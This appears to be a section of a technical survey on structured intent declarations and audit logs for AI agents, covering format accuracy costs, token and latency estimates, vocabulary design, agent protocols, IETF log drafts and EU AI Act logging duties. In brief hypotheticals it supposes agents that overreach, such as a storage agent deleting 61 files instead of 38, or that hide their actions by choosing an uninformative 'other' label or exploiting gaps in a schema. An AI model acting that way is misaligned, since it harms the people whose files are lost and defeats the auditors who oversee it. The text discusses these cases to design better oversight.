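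Most of the loss in the open-weight models came from the instruction to use a format, which lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of well-formed replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but did not improve the answers.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on grade-school mathematics. Asking three open-weight models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Verma concludes that the loss from enforcement varies so much between models that anyone planning to enforce JSON should first test the model they will deploy.

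*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) supports Lee and colleagues. It re-examined the question with eleven open-weight models and found that earlier comparisons had often changed the prompt along with the decoder. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better.

They also prove that this should happen under certain conditions. Let P(Y\*) be the probability that a model writes the correct answer Y\* after a given prompt and a given piece of reasoning. At each step along that answer, the decoder divides the probability of the next token by Z, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

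P′(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer can rise or stay the same but can't fall. In the storage agent's type field, the correct label, "change-state", rose from 0.3 to 0.75.

The proof has two conditions. The format must permit the correct answer, which a closed vocabulary may not do if none of its labels fits the act. The reasoning before the answer must also be the same in both cases. If the model has to reason inside the format, the decoder may change that reasoning, and then the proof no longer applies. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points, but Verma doesn't identify the cause.

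### Why the same model loses 36 points or none

Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on competition mathematics when asked for JSON. Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that JSON cut the same model's accuracy on 100 hard problems from 88.7 to 52.5 percent.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the form and the limit on the reply. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach, and write out and verify each step before it answered. Fan also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit the cap on 49 of the 100 problems. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's loss shrank to 4.7 points.

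Verma ran into the same problem. In an early test, the model had been left in a mode that produces long reasoning, and most of its replies hit the output limit before they were finished. The results seemed to show a format effect of 27 points. Anyone who adds a declaration to an agent with a tight output limit could mistake a cut-off reply for a loss of ability.

The limit doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, lost 28 points under Fan's long form although none of its replies hit the limit, and raising it barely helped. Fan argues that a model has limited capacity while it writes, so tracking brackets, field names and required sections competes with solving the problem unless the problem is easy for that model.

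Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to fit this account, scoring 88.7 percent in JSON and 89.3 percent when it reasoned freely. But when Fan later repeated the test with the long form, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent. Its scores in the other conditions held steady, so Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. That is possible, but the drop still makes the finding of no loss less secure.

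Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2 percent of 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, when reasoning freely and 91.0 percent in JSON. It solved ten problems only when reasoning freely and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be chance.

Fan's most useful result for log design comes from varying the form's length. All scores are percentages on the same set of hard problems.

| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field and an answer | Structured steps | Long form |
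|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 (later 60 and 63) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

A short form with room for reasoning barely reduced these models' accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the form had only an answer field, because the model answered without working through the problem.

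### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Models solve hard problems partly by writing out the steps, as Korbak and colleagues explained in their case for monitoring visible reasoning. A fixed format can interfere by making the model commit to an answer too early or by shortening its reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71 percent of formatted replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two replies were about the same length, and more than 40 percent turned wrong when the lengths differed most.

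It therefore helps to let the model finish its reasoning before the format applies. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- In the first, the model answered freely and then copied its answer into the format in a second call. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and worsened 2. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens.
- In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the formatted reply. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11.

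Fan got a similar result with a single prompt that told the model to think before formatting its answer. Haiku's score rose from 54.3 to 82.0 percent, compared with 89.0 percent when no format was required. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent without one.

Another method needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the decoder enforces the format. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens. It would suit an intent log well, since the agent could reason in prose and then fill in its declaration just before the tool call. The harness could store both the reasoning and the declaration.

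### From mathematics to short declarations

A declaration requires much less reasoning than a mathematics problem. The storage agent has already decided to delete the files and only needs to name the kind of act, the target and the reason. If the format tax comes mostly from fitting long reasoning into fields, the tax on a declaration of a few dozen tokens should be small. But Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format helps define what counts as a correct answer.

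Studies of short structured outputs give mixed results, and the large losses are in small models or in models that couldn't reason first:

- Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn 200 requests into calendar bookings. It got 91.5 percent right when asked for JSON, but only 48.0 percent when the decoder enforced the same fields. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.
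- On a standard test of tool calls, Verma found that enforcing a schema changed nothing for two models that already wrote valid calls. A third went from 52.0 to 57.5 percent correct.
- *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) had a model choose what to do next. With reasoning switched off, it recognised 50.6 percent of the cases that required a tool call when it answered in JSON, and 62.9 percent when it answered with a single token. With reasoning on, both formats scored above 93 percent.
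- GPT-4o-mini solved only 10 percent of Fan's mathematics problems when it had to submit its answer as a tool call and wrote no reasoning first, compared with 60 percent when it answered freely.

Ray's result is hard to reconcile with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Every booking was valid JSON even without enforcement, so a decoder that blocked only invalid text should have changed almost nothing. The software may have rejected harmless variations that an ordinary validity check accepts, such as a different order of fields or different spacing. Whatever the cause, an auditor would be worse off, because all the bookings were well formed and nearly all the errors were in the duration. The auditor could find those errors only by comparing the bookings with the original requests.

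Results from newer models are somewhat reassuring, although the tests don't isolate the effect of a declaration. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared JSON tool calls with calls written as program code, using 14 models released up to July 2026. All five Anthropic models and the three newest GPT generations did at least as well with code. Code scored up to 18.8 points higher on tasks that needed twelve or more calls in sequence, because each JSON call takes another model turn. A declaration attached to an existing call doesn't add a turn, so it wouldn't add to this disadvantage.

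*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) found that some models choose tools better in plain language, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with structured calls. The effect of a format therefore depends on the model's training. If models can learn to write tool calls in JSON, developers could probably train them to write declarations too.

A simple experiment would settle the question by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without declarations and counting how many they complete. Bobadilla and colleagues didn't compare EPISTEME with an ordinary harness in this way, and their tasks had no honest solution that would pass.

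### Replacing messages with short records

Fixed fields can also save money, because agents that share a history reread one another's messages at every turn. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, tested a protocol called PACT that cuts each message down to three fields before it enters the shared history:

- **Action** is what the agent did, or what the next agent should do.
- **State** is the evidence behind it, such as a retrieved passage or a tool's output.
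- **Result** is what the next agent needs to use, such as a fact or a revised plan.

The fields hold free text, so software can't check them as it can check values from a closed vocabulary. Each agent can still reason at length in private.

The researchers tried PACT in two arrangements. In one, two agents each held half the evidence for a question. In the other, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they used:

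| Method | Split evidence: score | Split evidence: tokens | Sequence: accuracy | Sequence: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages, full history | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Free messages, latest one only | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Debate among four agents | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

The split-evidence score, out of 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Token counts are averages per problem. PACT matched or beat the other methods and used the fewest tokens.

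The three fields worked better together than separately. On the split-evidence questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.9 with all three, 64.9 without the action and 65.2 without the state. With only the result, the messages were shortest, but the model scored 64.3 and the run used 12.9 percent more tokens.

Huang and colleagues also added PACT to two coding harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and ran each on 500 real software problems with Qwen3-14B. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short summary of the action required, the state it had observed and the effect it planned. Software then deleted all other prose from earlier turns but left the tool calls and their results. With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 problems, up from 97. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, but the tokens it read fell by half, from 314.6 million to 156.0 million.

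This is the closest anyone has come to testing how declarations affect real work, because a planned effect is a kind of declaration. It shows no sign of a large loss. But shortening the history may have helped the agents, which could hide some harm caused by writing the summaries, and the model is much weaker than current ones.

An auditor who has only the PACT records can't see the agents' reasoning. If the storage agent had mentioned the tmp-audit folder in its reasoning, its record might still show only that it had deleted last week's temporary exports from exports/tmp. The coordinating agent wouldn't see the remark either, so it couldn't question it.

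PACT controls what enters the shared history, so a harness can still keep the full text for auditors by saving it elsewhere before shortening it. The log must also show which version each agent received.

### An estimate of the tokens

Bobadilla and colleagues don't report how many tokens EPISTEME's declarations use, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume the following:

- Each turn of a model leads to one tool call, and every turn rereads everything in the shared history.
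- Each turn leaves a message of 300 tokens in that history.
- A declaration with a type, a target and a reason takes 40 tokens.
- The instructions for writing declarations take 300 tokens, and the model reads them at every turn.

If messages stay in the history, a model that makes n calls rereads earlier messages n(n − 1)/2 times in total. The median for Mistral Large 3 in the EPISTEME trial was 16 calls, which makes 120 rereadings. At 40 tokens per declaration, the model writes 16 × 40 = 640 tokens and rereads 120 × 40 = 4,800. It also reads 300 tokens of instructions on each call, or 16 × 300 = 4,800 in total. Declarations therefore add 640 tokens of writing and 9,600 of reading.

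If later turns include only the declarations, each rereading saves 260 tokens, or 31,200 in all. After subtracting the tokens used by the instructions, the run has 26,400 fewer input tokens than it would without declarations. The table repeats the calculation for 8 and 69 calls, the median and 95th percentile for Qwen3-235B in the same trial.

| Calls in the run | Extra tokens written | Extra tokens read if messages stay | Tokens of reading saved if declarations replace messages |
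|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 320 | 3,520 | 4,880 |
| 16 | 640 | 9,600 | 26,400 |
| 69 | 2,760 | 114,540 | 589,260 |

The SWE-agent trial provides a check on these numbers. Without PACT, the harness averaged about 43 calls per problem and read about 14,700 tokens per call. Over that many calls, adding the assumed declarations to the messages would increase reading by about 1,100 tokens per call, or 8 percent, while replacing the messages with them would save about 5,100. PACT saved about 7,100, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

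The saving in money may be much smaller. If a token costs five times as much to write as to read, replacing messages in the 16-call run saves a net equivalent of 23,200 tokens of reading. But a provider may charge far less for text it has already processed. If all this rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, avoiding it saves the equivalent of 2,640 full-price reading tokens, while the extra writing costs the equivalent of 3,200, so the run becomes slightly more expensive. An operator with such a discount has little financial reason to remove the prose from the history.

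### The delay before each action

The harness also has to check and record each declaration before it runs the command. Nian and colleagues cite measurements from Aegis, a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes signed records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was under 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1 percent of the response time.

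The delays reported for other systems are also too short for a user to notice. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which checks each proposed action and stores its justification, added about 12.4 milliseconds. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) took about 0.17 milliseconds to run all its checks on a request with one tool call, in a test on a single laptop without heavy traffic. These figures exclude EPISTEME's comparison of the workspace before and after each command, which takes longer in larger projects because it must process every file.

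Writing the declaration probably takes longer than checking it. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B produced about 144 tokens per second for each of eight simultaneous requests. At that speed, a 40-token declaration would take 0.28 seconds, more than thirty times the median delay in Aegis. Constrained decoding slowed the same model by a factor of 1.27, which would bring the time to 0.35 seconds.

False alarms could add far more delay than either. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. If each harmless call independently had that chance of being flagged, about one in six harmless 16-call runs would contain at least one false alarm. Some of those runs would have to wait for a person to approve the flagged call.

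## Whether a fixed vocabulary can cover open-ended work

EPISTEME's seven types include no accurate label for two ordinary acts, making a temporary edit and handing work to another agent. A designer can add a label for each, but agents that handle office work, research and programming will keep doing things that aren't on the list. A broad label such as "change-state" covers most of them, but it puts deleting a folder and correcting a spelling in the same category.

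### The Coordinator

Office workers met this problem in the 1980s, when Action Technologies, a company co-founded by Fernando Flores, sold a message system called The Coordinator. Flores had developed the ideas behind it with Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford. They held that people at work use language mainly to act, rather than to report facts. Somebody who writes "Can you send me the figures by Friday?" is making a request, and the other person has to agree, refuse or propose something else.

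To ask for something in The Coordinator, a user picked "request" from a menu, wrote the message in ordinary words and entered the dates by which they wanted an answer and a result. The recipient's menu then offered replies such as "promise", "counter-offer", "decline" and "report completion". The program used the labels and dates to track which promises were still open, and did not interpret the text. If a message fitted none of the labels, users could send it as "free-form", which left the request's status unchanged.

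Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised this design in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994). She argued that people work out what a remark amounts to as the exchange goes on, rather than encoding a finished intention in a message. To take an invented example, "The printer is out of paper again" may turn out to be a complaint, a warning or a request, depending on how a colleague responds. With a menu, the writer has to choose one of these before the colleague responds. Suchman also objected to the purpose of the labels. She saw The Coordinator as a system for "intention-accounting", and thought the theory behind it carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over an organisation's members.

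Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994). He accepted that categories can do harm when somebody imposes them without understanding the work, but he thought large organisations couldn't manage without them. People who rarely meet can't leave as much unsaid as colleagues who share a room and a history, so they need explicit records that they all read in the same way. For Winograd, the issue was how to design and introduce such categories.

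Suchman's worry about control applies less to agents, because their operators are supposed to control them. It still applies in part, because a log of agents' work also records what people like the analyst asked for. Her point about unfinished intentions is more relevant to agents. An agent may comment out line 22 as an experiment, see the tests pass and leave it commented out. The agent's next actions determine whether the edit was an experiment or a lasting change, so no label chosen beforehand would be reliable.

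Winograd's argument applies to agents too, because an outside auditor shares no history with them. A user who picked "promise" in the Coordinator was making a promise, not describing a state of mind, and colleagues could see whether the user kept it. Singh later wanted the same advantage for agent messages.

### One schema, several, or a negotiated one

Agent protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages with one another and with tools, differ in how much of the message format they fix in advance. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols. Two have a single schema, five let the parties choose among several, and two let agents negotiate a schema while they work. These protocols carry messages and aren't audit logs, but a log designer has the same options.

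The agents.json protocol, which describes a website's functions so that agents can use them, has a single schema. An intent log built this way would use the same form for every act. Software could apply each rule to every record, and an auditor would have to learn only one set of fields. But an agent whose act didn't fit the form would have to pick the nearest label or stop work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed to connect models to tools and data, allows each tool to have its own schema of typed inputs. A log could likewise have one form for deletions, with the paths and whether the files are recoverable, and another for emails, with the recipients and attachments.

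Such forms capture more detail, but rules that apply across several of them are harder to check. A ban on sharing the finance team's files has to cover both the recipients in the email form and the destination in a form for copying files. If the rule's author forgets the copying form, an agent could copy the files to a public folder, log the action truthfully and still pass the check.

Researchers at Oxford introduced Agora in 2024 to let agents negotiate their own message formats. By their account, two agents first talk in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange many similar messages, they write a "protocol document", a plain-text description of everything an agent must know to follow the format, and then switch to that format. Agents can therefore create formats for work that nobody foresaw.

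The agents design the format for their own needs, so it may leave out information an auditor needs. For example, the coordinating agent and the storage agent might agree on a deletion format with fields for the path and age of the files, but not the owner, because neither agent needs to know the owner to carry out the job. The rule on deleting other teams' files would then be undecidable even if all their messages were well formed, by the proposition that Nian and colleagues proved about missing fields.

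An auditor could also face 190 formats if each pair among 20 agents negotiated its own (20 × 19 / 2). The harness would at least have to store each protocol document and record which one applied to each message, or the records would become unreadable after the agents stopped using those formats. An operator could also require certain fields in every negotiated format, which would bring back a small fixed schema.

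Agora's designers describe the underlying trade-off as a trilemma. A protocol can't fully achieve all three of these at once:

- **versatility**, meaning that it supports many kinds of message;
- **efficiency**, meaning low computing and network costs;
- **portability**, meaning that any agent can adopt it with little effort.

Sander and colleagues conclude that fixed schemas are more efficient and portable, while negotiated formats are more versatile but take tokens and time to agree on. They base this on how the protocols work, not on measurements. Whether negotiation saves tokens overall also depends on how often agents reuse a format. If negotiating takes 3,000 tokens and makes each later message 120 tokens shorter, the agents need 25 messages to make up the difference, more than a one-off request to tidy a folder would involve.

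### Interfaces that dissolve

*Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) takes negotiation further. In its example, a storm closes a port, and a logistics agent asks the company's routing software for help but gets only the fixed reply "Route Unavailable". Under the paper's proposal, the agent would announce that it wants to deliver the container within 200 km of the port at a reasonable cost, time and quality. Warehouses and carriers would respond with offers, and the parties would agree on terms, carry them out and then dissolve the interface.

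They define the interface as existing only from the start of the interaction to the acknowledgement that ends it. This is attractive because programmers have no schema to maintain afterwards. But the log must then keep its own copy of the agreed terms, or an auditor might have the messages without the definitions needed to interpret them.

Correa de Sá and colleagues express the aim of the negotiation as minimising a quantity they call semantic entropy:

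H(S) = −Σ p(m_k | Φ, C_t) log p(m_k | Φ, C_t)

Here Φ is the intention, C_t is the context at time t, and p is the probability that message m_k fulfils the intention. Entropy is high when several messages seem equally likely to be right, and zero when one message is certain to be right.

The formula uses the agents' own probability estimates, so in the exports case it measures only how certain they are about what the analyst wants. Suppose they think she is equally likely to want her 38 files deleted or all 61. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0 if they become certain of either instruction, even if they wrongly agree to delete all 61. A person or a record of ownership still has to establish whether they are right.

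The proposal is a design and includes no empirical evaluation. It still fixes the outer form of messages, while leaving their content open. Every message is a JSON document with a field for its type, and the types include "intent" and "offer".

### Leaving room in a fixed schema

A designer can also add some flexibility to a fixed schema, most simply by including a value for acts that fit nowhere else, like "free-form" in The Coordinator. An agent could then log a hand-off as "other" instead of mislabelling it. But "other" makes no claim about the act that can be compared with its effects, so the type check can't test commands logged that way.

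An agent with something to hide could also choose "other" as its label. A harness could discourage this by treating "other" as the riskiest value and asking a person to approve the act. Designers should count how often agents choose "other", and for what, to learn which labels are missing.

Extension fields let a company record information the common schema lacks. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with seven action types and says software should preserve any fields it doesn't recognise in an action's details. A company could add the owner of each file without anyone's permission, and its own checker could enforce a rule about owners. An outside auditor's software would keep the new field but couldn't apply the rule until somebody explained what the field meant.

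Sharif also lets companies invent codes for why the system refused an action. The codes should start with the company's name, as in ACME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED, so that two companies don't use the same code for different things. A new action type, however, needs a published specification before it can join the official list. This requirement keeps the list consistent, but the process is far too slow for an agent that encounters an unlisted action in the middle of a task.

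New versions let a vocabulary grow but make new records harder to compare with older ones. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had no field for whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. A company could log a check after the action had finished, and the entry would look like proof that the check had come first. The second version, from August, requires a field with the value "pre_execution", "post_execution" or "concurrent". Records in the March format don't meet this requirement, and nobody can reliably fill in the missing value now. The format also requires every record to include the agent's software version but has no field for the format's own version, so a reader has to work that out from the fields present.

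The last option is a typed envelope around free text. A few fixed fields identify the sender, recipient, kind of act and target, and the agent can write anything in the body. The Coordinator worked this way, and so do most modern agent protocols. All seven agent communication protocols that Sander and colleagues examined can carry both text and structured data.

An envelope suits open-ended work because an agent can always explain an unusual act in the text. Software can check the fixed fields but can't reliably tell whether the text agrees with them. For example, an agent might label a hand-off "collect-info" and write inside, "List the old exports, then get rid of them." A language model could probably spot this contradiction, though it would make errors at the rates reported earlier. The harness can check more reliably once the receiving agent acts, because a deletion would contradict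 the label whatever the text meant.

The fixed fields therefore work best for what the harness can observe, such as which files changed, if any. These facts vary much less from task to task than purposes do. A research agent and an office assistant may have no goals in common, but both read, write, delete, send and delegate.

### Records that look alike but mean different things

A company with agents from several suppliers might convert all their logs to one schema. A November 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues reviews five systems that do this. Four rely on rules or converters that programmers write for each source. The fifth, FOAP, uses a language model to help convert events while the agents are running, and keeps the originals. It handles changing formats better, but it failed more often as the events became more varied.

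Wang and colleagues conclude that logs with the same structure can still differ in meaning. A converter may file two events under "action" because their fields match, even though the original systems used the word differently. Someone also has to extend the conversion rules when a new source has actions the existing rules don't cover. The conclusion is based on how these systems are built rather than on a count of wrongly matched records, so we don't know how common the problem is.

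Suppose one file store keeps deleted files for 30 days and another destroys them immediately, but both log "delete", a path and "success". An auditor who searches the combined log for irreversible deletions will find too many or too few, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the records. A field for whether a deletion can be undone would capture this difference, but someone would have to notice it first.

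The same word can have different meanings even within one format. In Sharif's format, "success" means that the action "completed as intended", but in a record written before the action, it means only that the system allowed the action to go ahead. A program that counted successes without checking when each record was written would count permitted actions as completed ones. In one of Sharif's examples, a record marked as written before a sanctions check contains the time the check took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand.

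"As intended" is also ambiguous. The storage agent's deletion of 61 files would presumably count as a success because the tool did what the call specified, even though neither the analyst nor the finance team wanted that result.

Adding interpretation to a log creates a related problem. Wang and colleagues point out that models and people may divide a log into meaningful stages at different points, and that some tools add reasoning the agent never wrote. FOAP sensibly keeps the original events, so an auditor who doubts a converted record can check them.

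### Draft formats for agent logs

Several groups are trying to agree on a common format, but they disagree on what "intent" means. Three of the proposals are drafts submitted to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless its editors replace it, and submitting one doesn't make it a standard.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail has no field for intent. Its seven action types are tool_call, tool_response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle. These describe events during an agent's run, and a read and a deletion are both logged as tool_call. To protect privacy, the format stores tool inputs, the agent's reasoning and descriptions of delegated tasks only as hashes. A company that keeps the full text stores it in a separate system.

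For the deleted exports, this record would contain the tool's name and a hash of its inputs, but not the path. If the company produced a copy of the call, the auditor could confirm that it was genuine. Without a copy, the auditor could only guess at the inputs and compare hashes. That may work for a short, predictable path, but an intruder could then do the same, so hashing protects such data less than it seems to.

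Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, use "intent" for something else again. Their chain records what content each agent or filter received and what it produced. Each entry holds a hash of the input and a hash of the output, and the agent signs the entry. Consecutive entries must satisfy

output_hash(i) = input_hash(i + 1)

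so a mismatch reveals that something changed the content between the two steps. In their scenario, an agent produces a harmful instruction, a filter misses it and a second agent acts on it. The first agent's operator then blames the filter. The signed hashes would settle who produced the instruction.

This would help fill a gap that Chen and colleagues found in existing logs, which often omit what each agent received. It could prove that the storage agent got exactly the message the coordinating agent sent. It wouldn't show what either agent meant to achieve, so "content chain" would be a clearer name.

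Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, use "intent" for what the user wants, as expressed in a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. They propose four types of record:

- **interaction records** for prompts, replies and approvals;
- **action records** for what happened where an action took effect;
- **delegation records** for authority that one party passes to another;
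- **authorization transition records** for changes in what an agent may do.

Shared identifiers link an action to the user's request. If a user asks for a cheap flight and a chain of three agents buys a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, the records should show which agent went wrong.

This draft is the only one of the three with a field called "target". In the sample record, the target is "calendar.service" and the operation is "create_event", so the target is the service the agent contacted, not the object it changed. A similar record of the exports case would name the file store and the deletion but none of the 61 files. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, so a later version could be more specific.

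Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to discuss forming a working group on the subject. In the request, Kühlewind listed a data model for audit records as the part that would have to be entirely new. The IETF declined the request on July 6, 2026, two months before the latest version of the architecture appeared.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents have no field for intent. The predefined values for the kind of operation include "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool", and developers may use their own if none fits. The tool's name and arguments are the nearest thing to a target.

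| Format | What "intent" means there | Fields closest to intent | Fields closest to a target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Not defined | Hashes of the reasoning and of the delegated task | Tool name, hash of the inputs | Individual draft; second version expires February 19, 2027 |
| Intent chain | Content received and produced | Signed hashes of input and output | None | First version was due to expire September 19, 2026 |
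| Auditing architecture | The user's prompt, approval or signed grant | Interaction record linked to the action | Target (a service) and operation | Individual draft; second version expires March 11, 2027 |
| OpenTelemetry | Not defined | Messages, if somebody chooses to collect them | Tool name and arguments | In development |

None of the four requires an agent to state, before it acts, which objects it means to affect. Another draft from May 2026, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, comes closer by tying its audit records to an "Intent Declaration Primitive", which a companion draft defines. The GAR draft was due to expire on November 24.

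These formats could be combined, since they cover different things. A log might take its links between user and action from Kühlewind and Birkholz, its hashes from Krishnan and colleagues, and its timing from OpenTelemetry. The intent fields would need distinct names, or a search for "intent" would return both the analyst's request and a hash of the storage agent's output.

### What EU law requires

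Regulation has so far not forced an agreement on fields. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An assistant that tidies folders would normally fall outside the rule unless it were part of such a system.

The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

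Article 12 sets no log format and doesn't mention an agent's intent. It also doesn't require logs to follow recognised standards, though Sharif's draft presents it as doing so.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2027. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which gives companies and the committees writing the standards more time.

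Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. ISO and IEC circulated a draft international standard on the logging of AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. Unless a standard requires agents to declare their intent, a company could plausibly comply with Article 12 by recording only events and effects.
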